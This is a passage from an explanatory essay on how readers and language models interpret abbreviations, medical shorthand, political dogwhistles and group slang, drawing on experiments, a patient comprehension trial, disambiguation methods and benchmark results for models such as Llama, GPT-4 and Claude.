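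Readers also use capital letters as a clue to how to pronounce an abbreviation. In *Parafoveal and Foveal Processing of Abbreviations During Eye Fixations in Reading*, Slattery, Schotter and colleagues (2011) changed what people saw at the edge of their vision just before they looked directly at an abbreviation. A reader about to reach NASA might first see NUSO, which is pronounceable, or NRSB, which is not. The results suggest that in ordinary sentences people expect a string of capitals to be a series of letter names. This clue is missing when the whole sentence is in capitals.

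Abbreviations still slow readers down a little. In *Processing words and Short Message Service shortcuts in sentential contexts* (Ganushchak, Krott and colleagues, 2013), 18 students read sentences that contained either a shortcut or the corresponding word. Their first look lasted 235 milliseconds on shortcuts and 219 on words, but they spent no longer on shortcuts overall. Shortcuts slow readers much more when a text is full of them. Manuel Perea and colleagues gave Spanish readers sentences written almost entirely in shortcuts, and they spent more than twice as long looking at the shortcuts as at the full words.

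How common a familiar acronym is may have little effect on how quickly its meaning comes to mind. Playfoot and Izura (2013), in *Imageability, age of acquisition, and frequency factors in acronym comprehension*, gave 50 students at Swansea University 146 acronyms and asked for the first word each one brought to mind. The students responded faster to acronyms that easily evoke a mental image and to those that people learn early in life, but frequency made no significant difference. Writers therefore can't assume that readers will grasp an abbreviation at once just because it is common.

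### What patients understand

The students in these experiments knew nearly all the abbreviations they read, but patients reading their own medical records often don't. Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, ran a randomised trial with 60 heart-failure patients, average age 66, at three American hospitals. All the patients read clinical text containing the same ten terms, which were abbreviated for 30 patients and spelled out for the other 30. On average, patients understood 62 percent of the terms when they were abbreviated and 95 percent when they were spelled out.

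| Abbreviation | Understood (%) | Full phrase | Understood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hrs | 93 | hours | 100 |
| MD | 93 | medical doctor | 100 |
| yo | 90 | year old | 100 |
| BP | 83 | blood pressure | 100 |
| ED | 67 | emergency department | 100 |
| pt | 67 | patient | 100 |
| hx | 43 | history | 100 |
| MI | 37 | myocardial infarction | 53 |
| HTN | 23 | hypertension | 97 |
| HF | 20 | heart failure | 100 |

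Only 20 percent of these patients understood "HF", although all of them had heart failure. Everyone who saw "heart failure" understood it, so they had the relevant knowledge. The pattern was almost the same for "HTN". For these terms, the full phrase cues something the reader already knows, like the title of the laundry passage in Bransford and Johnson's experiment.

"MI" is different because many patients don't know what a myocardial infarction is. Comprehension rose from 37 to 53 percent when it was spelled out, but the difference was not statistically significant. Expansion helps readers who know the phrase but don't recognise the letters. Those who have never learned the phrase need an explanation or a more familiar term, such as "heart attack". Expanding "hrs" and "MD" could improve comprehension only slightly because nearly everyone already understood them.

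The trial was small, and the groups differed somewhat by chance. For example, twelve of the patients who saw full phrases had graduate degrees, compared with six of those who saw abbreviations. The imbalance could hardly explain a rise from 20 to 100 percent, but it makes the size of the smaller effects less certain. All the patients had the same disease and spoke English, so other patients might find different terms difficult.

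Readers understood abbreviations such as "HTN" and "MI" much less often than clinicians had estimated. The Association for Psychological Science's *Alienating the Audience* warns scientific writers against the same mistake of overestimating what readers understand. A writer can spell out a term in a few seconds, but hospitals would need software to expand the abbreviations in the millions of medical notes already written. Grossman Liu and colleagues ran their trial partly to find out whether such software would be worth the expense.

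### Finding a definition in the text

Software can expand an abbreviation most easily when the writer has defined it. Scientific authors usually do this at first use, giving the full phrase followed by the short form in brackets, as in "She has a long history of hypertension (HTN)." In 2003 Ariel Schwartz and Marti Hearst published a simple algorithm that finds these definitions in biomedical articles.

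1. The algorithm checks whether the text in brackets could be an abbreviation. It must have between two and ten characters and at most two words, contain a letter, and begin with a letter or digit. "HTN" meets these conditions.
2. It then selects the words just before the brackets. The maximum number of words is either the number of characters in the abbreviation plus five, or twice the number of characters, whichever is smaller. For "HTN" these are eight and six, so it selects six words: "has a long history of hypertension".
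3. Starting from the right, it matches the letters one at a time. The N matches the last letter of "hypertension", and the T matches the nearest earlier "t", in the middle of the same word.
4. The first letter of the abbreviation must match the beginning of a word. Moving further left, the algorithm reaches the "h" that begins "hypertension", and it returns everything from there to the brackets.

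Working from the right keeps the result short. If the algorithm had worked from the left, it would have matched the H to "has" and returned all six words. The method can also handle abbreviations that take letters from the middle of a word, such as "HTN". But it finds no expansion in "He had a heart attack (MI)", which a doctor would understand immediately, because the words before the brackets contain neither an "m" nor an "i".

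The writer has put the definition in the text, so neither the algorithm nor a human reader needs to know anything about hypertension to find it. The method would work just as well for an abbreviation the writer had just made up. But doctors rarely define abbreviations in their notes, and the forum writer who complained about "BLM" did not define it either, so the reader has to supply the expansion.

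### Choosing among known meanings

When the text contains no definition, software can consult a list of possible meanings and estimate which is most likely. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine how common each meaning is with how well it fits the context. If *s* is a meaning and *c* is the context, then

*P*(*s* | *c*) = *P*(*c* | *s*) *P*(*s*) / Σ *P*(*c* | *s*′) *P*(*s*′)

where the sum covers all the meanings *s*′ on the list. *P*(*s*) is the share of cases in which the abbreviation has that meaning, before anyone looks at the context. *P*(*c* | *s*) is the probability of finding this context when the abbreviation has that meaning.

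Suppose "ED" in a hospital's notes can mean emergency department, erectile dysfunction or eating disorder. One note containing "ED" also mentions sildenafil, the drug sold as Viagra. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Meaning | How common | Probability of "sildenafil" | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.00090 | 7% |
| Erectile dysfunction | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.01200 | 93% |
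| Eating disorder | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 | 0.2% |

"Emergency department" is by far the most common meaning of "ED", but the drug's name is 200 times more likely to appear in a note about erectile dysfunction. That is enough to make "erectile dysfunction" the more likely meaning when the note names the drug.

Now suppose the note says that the patient was "seen in ED" and takes sildenafil. The words "seen in" might come before "ED" 20 percent of the time when it means the emergency department, and 0.5 percent of the time when it means either of the others. If the two clues are independent, the software can also multiply by these figures. Emergency department then becomes the most likely meaning again, at 75 percent. Real clues are seldom fully independent, so this shortcut can make the result look more certain than it should.

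The result also depends on where the note comes from. In a urology clinic, "ED" might mean erectile dysfunction 84 percent of the time and emergency department 15 percent. The same two clues would then give a 97 percent probability of erectile dysfunction. A urologist and an emergency nurse, who belong to different communities in Clark's terms, could therefore reasonably expand "ED" differently in the same note.

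This method fails when the correct meaning is not on the list. If a school nurse writes "ED" for "education", that meaning has zero probability, and the calculation will return one of the three listed meanings, however badly they fit. The same thing happened in the BLM calculation when Black Lives Matter was missing from the reader's network.

Researchers need labelled examples to estimate these probabilities and test the results. One well-known collection is the Clinical Abbreviation Sense Inventory (CASI), which pairs abbreviations from medical notes with their meanings. *Clinical Insights*, a review of medical language models (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2024), names CASI as a main dataset for clinical acronyms and lists BioBERT and ClinicalBERT among the notable models for this task. Researchers train these earlier language models further on labelled examples. The models use the surrounding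 words without anyone having to estimate a probability for each clue by hand, but in this task they still choose among meanings in the training data.

Accuracy on such datasets can be misleadingly high when one meaning dominates. In the hospital example, a program that always answered "emergency department" would be right 90 percent of the time without using the context. Macro F1 reveals this weakness by giving each meaning equal weight. For each meaning, it combines precision (the share of the program's answers with that meaning that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) into one score, then averages the scores across meanings. The program would score 0.95 for "emergency department" and zero for the other two meanings, giving a macro F1 of 0.32.

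### How language models expand abbreviations

Current language models can expand an abbreviation without choosing from a list, so they can produce meanings that a list leaves out, but also meanings that nobody uses. *ACE-ICD* (Le, Haddadan and Thieu, 2025) tested four versions of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a large collection of American hospital records. An earlier team had made the test set by replacing full phrases in the notes with abbreviations and keeping the original phrases as the correct answers.

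Le and colleagues told each model to expand all the acronyms in a passage, without giving it any examples. Even the smallest model, with one billion parameters, found 84.5 percent of the abbreviations, but it expanded only 18.8 percent correctly. The largest, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, found 90.5 percent and expanded 60.8 percent correctly. The expansion scores count missed abbreviations as errors, so the largest model correctly expanded about two thirds of the abbreviations it found.

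To count towards the 60.8 percent figure, an answer had to match the wording of the original phrase exactly. Le and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, which accepts answers at least 70 percent similar to the original in spelling. Scores on this measure were up to four percentage points higher. The examples below all come from the largest model.

| Abbreviation | Model's expansion | Correct phrase | Lenient score |
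|---|---|---|---|
| dvt | deep vein thrombosis | deep venous thrombosis | right |
| angio | angiography | angiogram | wrong |
| dec | dead | deceased | wrong |
| p.a. | personal assistant | physician assistant | wrong |
| pms | previous medical symptoms | premenstrual syndrome | wrong |
| vma | visual motor assessment | vanillylmandelic acid | wrong |
| opa | office of personnel administration | oropharyngeal airway | wrong |

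Some of these answers are good enough for most purposes. "Dead" and "deceased" mean the same thing, so even the lenient score probably underestimates how often the model recovered the meaning. The last four are real mistakes, and the last three are especially hard to notice because they fit the letters. "Visual motor assessment" would pass Schwartz and Hearst's letter-matching test, and it sounds medical. A patient who read the original "vma" would at least know that it needed explaining, but one who read "visual motor assessment" would have no reason to suspect that the note was about an acid that doctors measure in urine.

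Le and colleagues also tested whether expansion errors matter in practice. They trained a system to assign diagnosis codes to medical notes, using both the original notes and versions in which Llama had expanded the abbreviations. The smallest model's expansions made the system less accurate than it was without expansions. The middle-sized models, which expanded 30 to 50 percent of abbreviations correctly, helped slightly, and the largest helped most. So expansions can be useful even when more than a third don't match the original phrase, at least for software that also has the original notes. Le and colleagues suggest that many of the errors did little harm because they involved abbreviations unrelated to any diagnosis code.

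Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and the test used a single plain instruction, so the result is poor evidence of what the best models can do now. It also does not show that the model was worse than people, since that comparison would require doctors to expand the same abbreviations.

Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025) reported much better results with GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, they had it rewrite 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic. It expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note. The expansions received an average quality rating of 4.74 out of 5, but GPT-4 was itself one of the raters, alongside a human expert. The researchers examined only 20 notes in detail for lost information, and found none.

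The neurology notes were also easier than they might seem. Hier and colleagues cite "MS" as a dangerous abbreviation because it can mean multiple sclerosis, mental status or morphine sulfate. But most of the patients had multiple sclerosis, and the instructions gave "multiple sclerosis" as the expansion of "MS", so the prior probability of that meaning was high. Cases in which a neurologist used "MS" for the patient's mental status would be harder, and an average rating doesn't show how GPT-4 handled them. Hier and colleagues accept that language models can't resolve an ambiguity when the context is unclear or incomplete.

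They also instructed GPT-4 to replace "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". This makes sense for a database that needs standard terms, but for the heart-failure patients in the trial, it would have replaced a familiar phrase with one that barely half of them understood.

Research from 2026 covers newer models but mostly tests related tasks rather than expansion itself. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) gave 17 models questions about numbers in medical notes. Their performance could fall substantially when the notes' style changed, especially when the notes used abbreviations or left out units of measurement. A model that fails such a question may have misunderstood an abbreviation, or it may have understood the abbreviation and made a mistake with the numbers.

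*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on finding medical terms in a text and assigning each its code from a standard catalogue. Depending on the setup, the two models invented between 11 and 14 percent of the codes. When GPT-5.2 looked up entries in the catalogue first, it invented none, but its answers still overlapped very little with the correct ones. A list can therefore stop a model from inventing answers without ensuring that it picks the right ones. These rates are not estimates of how often the models invent expansions of abbreviations, because a catalogue code is an arbitrary number, whereas the words around an abbreviation give clues to its meaning.

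### Abbreviations that only some people know

Some abbreviations are hard because only a small group uses them. In focus groups described in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, doctors and medical educators gave examples such as "NAEON" (no acute events overnight), "MOP" (mother of the patient) and "ISO" (in the setting of). They said some abbreviations mean different things across specialties and even within one, so colleagues as well as patients may misunderstand them. Doctors compared learning this shorthand to joining a "secret society". A general list of abbreviations may leave out "MOP", or include "ISO" only as the name of the international standards organisation.

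A language model can have the same difficulty if it has rarely encountered an abbreviation's local meaning, or has encountered another meaning far more often. One solution is to supply the missing knowledge, which *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) tried by putting a glossary of 20 terms before a question about heating and ventilation equipment. The question contained 17 technical abbreviations, including "DX", which refrigeration engineers use for direct expansion, a type of cooling circuit, but which usually means diagnosis in a hospital. The results were consistent with the glossary reducing errors from ambiguous abbreviations, but the model sometimes filled too much of its answer with definitions. A later version of the method included only the terms that appeared in the question.

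A glossary removes the need to guess which community the writer belongs to, but somebody has to compile it and keep it up to date. It also can't resolve an abbreviation that one clinic uses in two ways. The model then needs more of the surrounding text, or has to mark the meaning as uncertain for the user. Most tests count only correct expansions, so marking a meaning as uncertain earns no credit.

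High scores on public datasets are also hard to interpret, because a model may have seen the answers in training. When researchers replace a full phrase with an abbreviation to make a test, the original note still contains the answer. Neveditsin and colleagues list MIMIC-III as training data for several medical language models, including ClinicalBERT, so a test made from those notes could ask such a model to restore a sentence it has already processed. No direct evidence shows that this happened with Llama 3.1, and its score of 60.8 percent suggests that it had not memorised most of the answers. Notes written after a model's training ended would make a fairer test. Researchers could also invent abbreviations and define them earlier in the text, much as Barnes and colleagues taught children facts about the planet Gan. That would measure whether a model can use a new definition, but not whether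 it knows the abbreviations that real writers leave unexplained.

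## References to groups, events and public disputes

When George W. Bush said that he opposed the Dred Scott decision, many people wondered why he bothered. In that 1857 ruling, the US Supreme Court held that enslaved people remained their owners' property even in free territories, and nobody expects a modern president to defend it. Opponents of abortion took the remark to mean that Bush opposed abortion too, as Saul (2016) explains in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation and Philosophy of Language*. They often mention Dred Scott together with Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that gave American women a constitutional right to abortion. Some compare the two as bad rulings that had to be overturned, others as cases in which the court failed to recognise someone as a person.

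"Dred Scott" is a social reference here because it refers to a public dispute without explaining it. A social reference may consist of ordinary words, so unlike an abbreviation, it may not look as if it needs explaining. Readers who miss it can still make sense of the sentence and may never find out that they missed anything.

### From a phrase to a dispute, and from there to a side

Saul suggests that Bush's listeners could have worked out his meaning as an implicature. Spelled out in full, the reasoning might go like this:

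1. Bush says he opposes the decision, but so does everyone else, so he must have some other reason to mention it.
2. Opponents of abortion often bring up the same decision.
3. Abortion fits the occasion, for example a discussion of which judges a president should appoint.
4. People who connect the two rulings mostly want to see Roe overturned.
5. Bush is probably one of them.

In steps 1 to 3 the listener identifies the dispute, and in steps 4 and 5 the listener infers which side the speaker is on. That inference can be wrong even when the listener has identified the right dispute. Saul imagines a left-wing candidate who hears an opponent condemn Dred Scott, fears that silence might look like support for slavery, and condemns it as well. Anti-abortion voters would recognise the reference and wrongly conclude that the candidate is on their side. Listeners can make the same mistake when someone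 repeats a phrase to quote, mock or criticise it.

Readers usually have more evidence about the topic than about the writer's position. Several words in a sentence may point to the same dispute, but readers may have to infer the writer's side from a single word, or by judging whether the writer is reporting a view or endorsing it. Allein and colleagues collected a sentence in which the writer says that many people in the comments believe women are much pickier than men about appearance. One reader thought the writer believed the opposite. This was a reasonable guess, because writers often use "many people believe" to introduce a view they are about to reject, but they also use it for views they share.

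Another writer complained that the ANC, the party that led the struggle against apartheid in South Africa, had put Marxist policies ahead of building the country. One reader wrote, "Author is supporting apartheid." That reader evidently knew the party's history, but treated criticism of the party as support for the system it had fought. A second reader wrote that the country had given importance to socio-economic policies, which is on topic but omits the complaint.

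### The judge and the woman who cannot give birth

The remark that a judge should verify that a woman "physically cannot give birth" contains no name or slogan to look up, so its reader had to identify the dispute from ordinary words.

The word "judge" makes this a legal matter, and "verified" implies that the woman's own statement is not enough. "Once again" presupposes that the writer has already given a judge a similar task. The writer therefore seems to be working through the conditions of some rule, but the sentence doesn't state what the rule is about, and at least three topics would fit.

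| Possible topic | Why a judge might check | What this would suggest about the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | To allow an exception to a ban | Accepts a ban in general, but also an exception |
| Surrogacy | To limit it to women who cannot carry a pregnancy | Wants to restrict surrogacy |
| A legal dispute between spouses | To settle a disputed claim of infertility | Little about women's rights |

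Abortion is a good guess because people on r/ChangeMyView often argue about it. The post's title may have named the topic, but Allein and colleagues do not give the title for this example. They found that readers' rewordings followed more often from the title and sentence together than from the sentence alone, so many readers probably used the title.

Even if the topic is abortion, the summary "Women should not have autonomy over their own bodies" goes well beyond the remark. It turns a rule for one situation into a general principle and leaves out the exception, the only part of the rule that would let a woman avoid giving birth. "Autonomy" is also a word the rule's opponents would choose, so the writer might well reject the summary. The reader did have some grounds for it, because requiring a judge's approval takes part of the decision away from the woman. A more cautious rewording would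 be "A court, and not just the woman, should decide whether she is unable to give birth."

Allein and colleagues warn that readers might not have mentioned social conflicts if they had seen more of the post. Without the rest of it, the public dispute was the most informative context they had.

### Dogwhistles

Writers sometimes want only part of their audience to recognise a reference. A dogwhistle carries an extra meaning for some of the audience and seems ordinary to the rest. The political use of the term began with opinion polls. In 1988, Richard Morin of the *Washington Post* wrote about small changes in wording that produced very different answers, because respondents "hear something in the question that researchers do not". The idea that politicians deliberately use such wording came later.

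Saul distinguishes explicit dogwhistles, which the intended audience consciously recognises, from implicit ones, which influence people without their noticing. Explicit dogwhistles need not be sinister. Saul mentions Bugs Bunny cartoons with references to old films, including *Last Tango in Paris*, that amuse parents but that children don't understand.

Bush used an explicit dogwhistle in his 2003 State of the Union address, when he spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. Most people heard a patriotic flourish, but many evangelical Christians recognised words from "There Is Power in the Blood", a hymn about the power of Christ. Saul says they might have understood Bush to mean that the power of Christ is at work in the American people, or simply taken the phrase as a sign that he talks as they do and is therefore one of them. When Saul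 presented this example in the United States, some Christians thought the first interpretation was exactly right, while others said it would make the sentence heretical. People can therefore share the background knowledge needed to notice a reference and still disagree about what it adds to the sentence.

Robert Henderson and Elin McCready separate these two messages in a theory that *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) summarises. A speaker conveys both a message and a persona, the kind of person he or she is. The in-group recognises both, while everyone else gets only the message and takes it literally. In a Type I dogwhistle, the in-group learns only the persona beyond the literal message. In a Type II dogwhistle, the message also implies something more. "Wonder-working power" is Type I if it only shows that Bush belongs to the in-group, and his remark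 about Dred Scott looks like Type II because it also implies a view on abortion. In both cases he could say that he meant only the literal words.

Implicit dogwhistles fit this theory less easily. Saul's main example is a television advertisement from George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign. It attacked his opponent, Michael Dukakis, over a scheme that gave prisoners temporary leave, and described Willie Horton, a prisoner who committed rape and assault while on leave. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was Black. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that more exposure to the advertisement made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush, although it did not make voters more resentful. The link weakened after Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Other events in the campaign could also have affected voters, but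 Mendelberg ran experiments too, in which resentment affected people's policy preferences after an advertisement that hinted at race but not after one that mentioned it openly.

On most accounts of communication, including Grice's, a message succeeds when the audience recognises what the speaker intends, but Saul points out that an implicit dogwhistle fails as soon as the audience recognises the intention. The philosopher Jason Stanley had suggested that words such as "welfare" slip a demeaning claim about Black people into the common ground. Saul replies that in the experiments, attitudes people already held began to influence a decision, but people did not acquire a new belief.

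Allein and colleagues asked readers to include hidden messages. This instruction may reveal an explicit dogwhistle, but it changes how an implicit one works.

Speakers can also use dogwhistles without knowing it. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, gave many speeches about "states' rights" because he opposed federal power in general. Segregationists had long used the same phrase to defend their laws, so his campaign team could replay the speeches in the South, where voters would hear support for segregation. Saul thinks reporters also spread the Horton advertisement's effect unintentionally when they kept showing it in stories about crime or negative campaigning. A phrase's effect on its audience is therefore poor evidence of what the speaker wanted.

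### Two listeners and one phrase

Readers can use Bayes' rule to choose between meanings of an abbreviation, and the rule can also show how background knowledge changes what people conclude about a speaker. Suppose an unknown candidate uses the phrase "wonder-working power" in a speech, and only one of two listeners knows the hymn it comes from. Before the speech, both think it 25 percent likely that the candidate is an evangelical Christian, 15 percent likely that the candidate is not one but is courting evangelical votes, and 60 percent likely that the candidate is neither evangelical nor courting those votes. These numbers are illustrative.

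The listener who knows the hymn thinks an evangelical, or someone courting evangelicals, has a 4 percent chance of using the phrase in a speech, compared with 0.2 percent for anyone else. The listener who doesn't know the hymn takes the phrase as ornate praise and thinks any politician has a 1 percent chance of using it.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of the phrase (knows the hymn) | After | Chance of the phrase (does not) | After |
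|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical | 25% | 4% | 58% | 1% | 25% |
| Courting evangelicals | 15% | 4% | 35% | 1% | 15% |
| Neither | 60% | 0.2% | 7% | 1% | 60% |

For the listener who knows the hymn, the products are 0.0100, 0.0060 and 0.0012, which are 58, 35 and 7 percent of their total. For the other listener, the phrase is equally likely under every explanation, so the probabilities do not change.

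The listener who knows the hymn is now 93 percent sure that the phrase has something to do with evangelicals, but has learned nothing about whether the candidate is sincere. Believers and vote-seekers would use the phrase equally often, so the candidate is still five-thirds as likely to be a believer as a vote-seeker, the same as before the speech. Without other evidence, such as how the candidate talks when no evangelicals are listening, the listener's judgment of the candidate's sincerity depends on what the listener already assumed about politicians.

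### Experiments with listeners

The political scientist Bethany Albertson tested whether people who know the hymn respond differently. She showed people a video of an invented candidate for Congress, Mike Reynolds, giving a speech based on Bush's. In different versions, the last sentence contained "wonder-working power", an openly religious phrase or nothing religious. Participants included 402 Pentecostal Christians and 783 members of the general public. About 89 percent of the Pentecostals recognised "wonder-working power" as coming from a hymn, compared with 9 percent of the public.

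Participants rated their impression of Reynolds and how likely they were to vote for him, both on scales from 1 to 5. The averages below are for Pentecostals who knew the phrase and members of the public who did not.

| | Hymn phrase | Openly religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals: impression | 3.94 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Pentecostals: voting | 3.51 | 3.42 | 3.27 |
| Public: impression | 3.61 | 3.44 | 3.66 |
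| Public: voting | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.35 |

Pentecostals liked Reynolds best when he used the hymn phrase, though the differences in voting narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the public, the openly religious version harmed him most. The hymn phrase left the public's impression of him almost unchanged, but its voting score was about halfway between those of the other two versions, so it may have lost him some support.

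Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley studied a phrase that their respondents may not have recognised as a reference. Saul reports that in 2005 or earlier they asked people whether to spend money on new prisons or on antipoverty programmes. A random half were told the prisons were for "violent criminals", and the rest were told they were for "violent inner city criminals". Respondents had already answered questions about racial stereotypes and about whether the justice system treats races fairly.

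These racial attitudes were related to the choice only when the wording included "inner city". In that version, people who held negative stereotypes and thought the system fair were more likely to favour prisons, while people with the opposite views were more likely to oppose them. The phrase moved the two groups in opposite directions, so its effect might not have shown up in average support. Saul adds that some of the more liberal respondents may have consciously noticed the phrase and reacted against it, in which case it was an implicit dogwhistle for some people and an explicit one for others.

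Even ordinary political vocabulary may have such effects. Nicholas Valentino and colleagues showed people versions of an advertisement for George W. Bush that criticised "wasteful" government programmes, changing only the pictures. Even when the pictures were neutral ones, such as the Statue of Liberty, racial resentment predicted people's preferred candidate more strongly than it did after a non-political advertisement. Saul concludes that "government spending" has itself become a racial dogwhistle. Because the comparison was with a non-political advertisement, a simpler explanation is possible. Any argument about spending might make people think along party lines, and resentment is related to party. But that would not explain why the link between resentment and candidate preference disappeared when the pictures showed Black people in ways that contradicted the stereotype.

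More recent experiments show that a dogwhistle's audience does not always divide neatly into people who recognize it and people who don't. *White by Another Name?* reports four preregistered experiments with 4,307 Christian American adults. White Christians who read about bias against Christians then perceived more bias against white people, but Black Christians did not. White Christians also thought a politician who worried about anti-Christian bias would be more willing to fight for white people.

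In the University of Washington's *How claims of anti-Christian bias can serve as racial dog whistles* (2024), one of the researchers explains that Black people did not equate the two kinds of bias, but still assumed that politicians were using the claim strategically. On Henderson and McCready's account, people outside the in-group take the message literally, but these listeners were outside it and still alert to the second meaning, perhaps because they had more reason to be. The same researcher thinks that a politician as religious as Mike Pence, the former vice president, probably does mean to talk about anti-Christian bias, and signals a commitment to white voters inadvertently.

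### Language models and documented dogwhistles

A language model's ability to decode a dogwhistle depends partly on how much help its instructions give. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dogwhistles, mostly American, and asked a 2022 version of GPT-3 what they meant. They varied whether the instructions defined the term "dogwhistle" and whether they hinted that the expression "secretly" meant something. One researcher read all 5,760 answers and counted how many contained the hidden meaning.

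| | No hint of a secret | Hint of a secret |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a dogwhistle | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| Definition of a dogwhistle | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of 80 percent of the dogwhistles at least once, so it had come across many meanings that it did not give when asked without a hint. The hint also removes the hardest part of the task, because someone reading a political speech gets no warning that a phrase has a second meaning.

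Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tested models on 100 examples, half of which contained a dogwhistle. In another 25, a word that can be a dogwhistle appeared in its ordinary sense. The models had to decide whether each example contained a dogwhistle, identify it and explain it. For comparison, 62 paid crowdworkers did the same task, but chose the expression and its meaning from lists.

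| Correct answers (%) | Crowdworkers | GPT-4, no examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dogwhistle? | 66.8 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| Which expression is it? | 49.0 | 59.8 | 75.5 |
| What does it mean? | 47.3 | 54.6 | 73.5 |

Every model did better than the crowdworkers, who represented the general public rather than the dogwhistles' intended audience. The general public isn't supposed to notice a successful dogwhistle. Two researchers with experience in the field decided the correct answers, so experts would presumably have scored far higher. The result shows that models from 2023 and 2024 could recognize more documented dogwhistles than a typical member of the public, which is unsurprising because they were trained on far more text than a person reads.

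Models were better at detecting dogwhistles than at identifying the words that formed them. Kruk and colleagues found many cases in which a model correctly answered that an example contained a dogwhistle but then picked out some other provocative phrase. A model can therefore answer correctly from a general impression that the writer is hostile.

In a separate test, Kruk and colleagues gave the model an expression and its hidden meaning, then asked it to sort about ten sentences by whether they used that meaning, so the model only had to judge the context. GPT-4 did best, especially when the researchers ran the test several times and kept only the answers that never changed. They used this method to find 16,550 probable dogwhistles among some seven million passages from Reddit and the US Congress.

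### Slang and codes that few outsiders know

Many groups have vocabulary that outsiders find hard to understand, but most of it is not secret. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, separate coded language, in which a writer deliberately disguises the meaning, from jargon and dialect, which are opaque only to people who have never learned them. By this definition, ordinary slang belongs with jargon. The title comes from a Google Maps restaurant review. The Chinese for "not tasty", *bu hao chi*, sounds like *bao chi* when spoken quickly, and *bao chi* can be translated word for word as "newspaper eat". A Chinese speaker can work out the complaint by saying it aloud, but a restaurant owner who relies on a translation sees nonsense.

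Slang can also mark its user as a group member when the subject is harmless. In *IYKYK* (internet shorthand for "if you know, you know"), de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the vocabulary of two extremist forums, one misogynist and one white supremacist. One of the milder posts recommends exercise to "looksmaxx and healthmaxx", which Llama 3.3 correctly explained as improving one's looks and health. The ending "-maxx" keeps its meaning from word to word, so a model that knows it can understand a combination it has never seen. In another post, the same model took the forum's word for suicide to mean forming a romantic relationship, because the word's ordinary meaning gave no clue to the forum's use.

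Doctoral researchers who specialise in these communities judged 3,050 words from each forum. They counted a word as in-group language if someone's use of it in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that person belonged to the group. Llama 3.3, the best of seven models, had an F1 score of 80.0 percent on the misogynist forum's words and 64.4 percent on the other forum's.

The gap between these scores is misleading because the experts had accepted 1,401 words from the misogynist forum as in-group language and only 399 from the white supremacist forum. A program that labelled every word as in-group would score about 63 percent on the misogynist forum and 23 percent on the white supremacist one. Llama 3.3 therefore beat that baseline by more on the white supremacist forum, even though its score there was lower.

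Llama 3.3 defined the misogynist forum's terms better when it was given examples of their use. It defined 44.7 percent correctly when given only the word and a general description of in-group language, and 90.3 percent when given full instructions and ten posts containing the word. Models from 2024 could thus learn much of a group's vocabulary from context, as new members of the forum presumably do. But someone first had to pick out each word and find ten posts that used it. A reader who meets a term once, in a single sentence, doesn't have those examples.

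### Why new and rare codes are harder

Models decode well-known dogwhistles more easily because journalists and academics have already explained them. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 succeeded partly because articles and posts had exposed particular phrases. When they asked it to list dogwhistles, it named 69 percent of those in their glossary that politicians might use, but only 13 percent of those from online communities. GPT-3's training data may include the forums where the online terms originated, but people there have little reason to explain them.

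Publicity can also make a coded phrase lose its effect. In 1988, the members of Congress who mentioned Willie Horton were mostly very conservative. Once critics had condemned the advertisement about him as racist, more liberal members began to mention him, and his name no longer worked as a dogwhistle. By the time a phrase appears in a glossary, the people who used it may have moved on to another. In that case, a model trained on older text will recognise the outdated phrase better than its replacement.

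In *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to help label 53,622 comments from French online forums and found that it occasionally failed to recognise a name or an acronym. They regard this as an advantage, because memorised facts go out of date, whereas human moderators can often infer from context that a comment is hostile. But context doesn't reveal hostility when the rest of the comment is innocuous, and dogwhistles are meant to look innocuous.

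Another approach is to describe the general methods people use to disguise meanings, so that a model can recognise a new code that uses a known method. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods into 11 classes, such as altered spelling, words that sound alike, emoji and borrowing from another language. The researchers collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from the social network Bluesky, written between October 2025 and May 2026. Two trained annotators found coded language in 45 percent of them. The researchers then tested three models with and without a description of the 11 classes.

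| | Correct posts (%) | Coded expressions found (%) | Correct among those flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 → 84.3 | 48.3 → 62.3 | 79.1 → 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 → 83.2 | 61.8 → 66.0 | 74.6 → 72.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 → 82.8 | 53.4 → 58.9 | 68.3 → 71.3 |

Even with the description, the models misjudged about one post in six and missed at least a third of the coded expressions. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.85 on whether a post contained coded language), so ambiguity probably does not explain most of the errors. However, no untrained readers took the test, so the models may have done no worse than an ordinary TikTok user.

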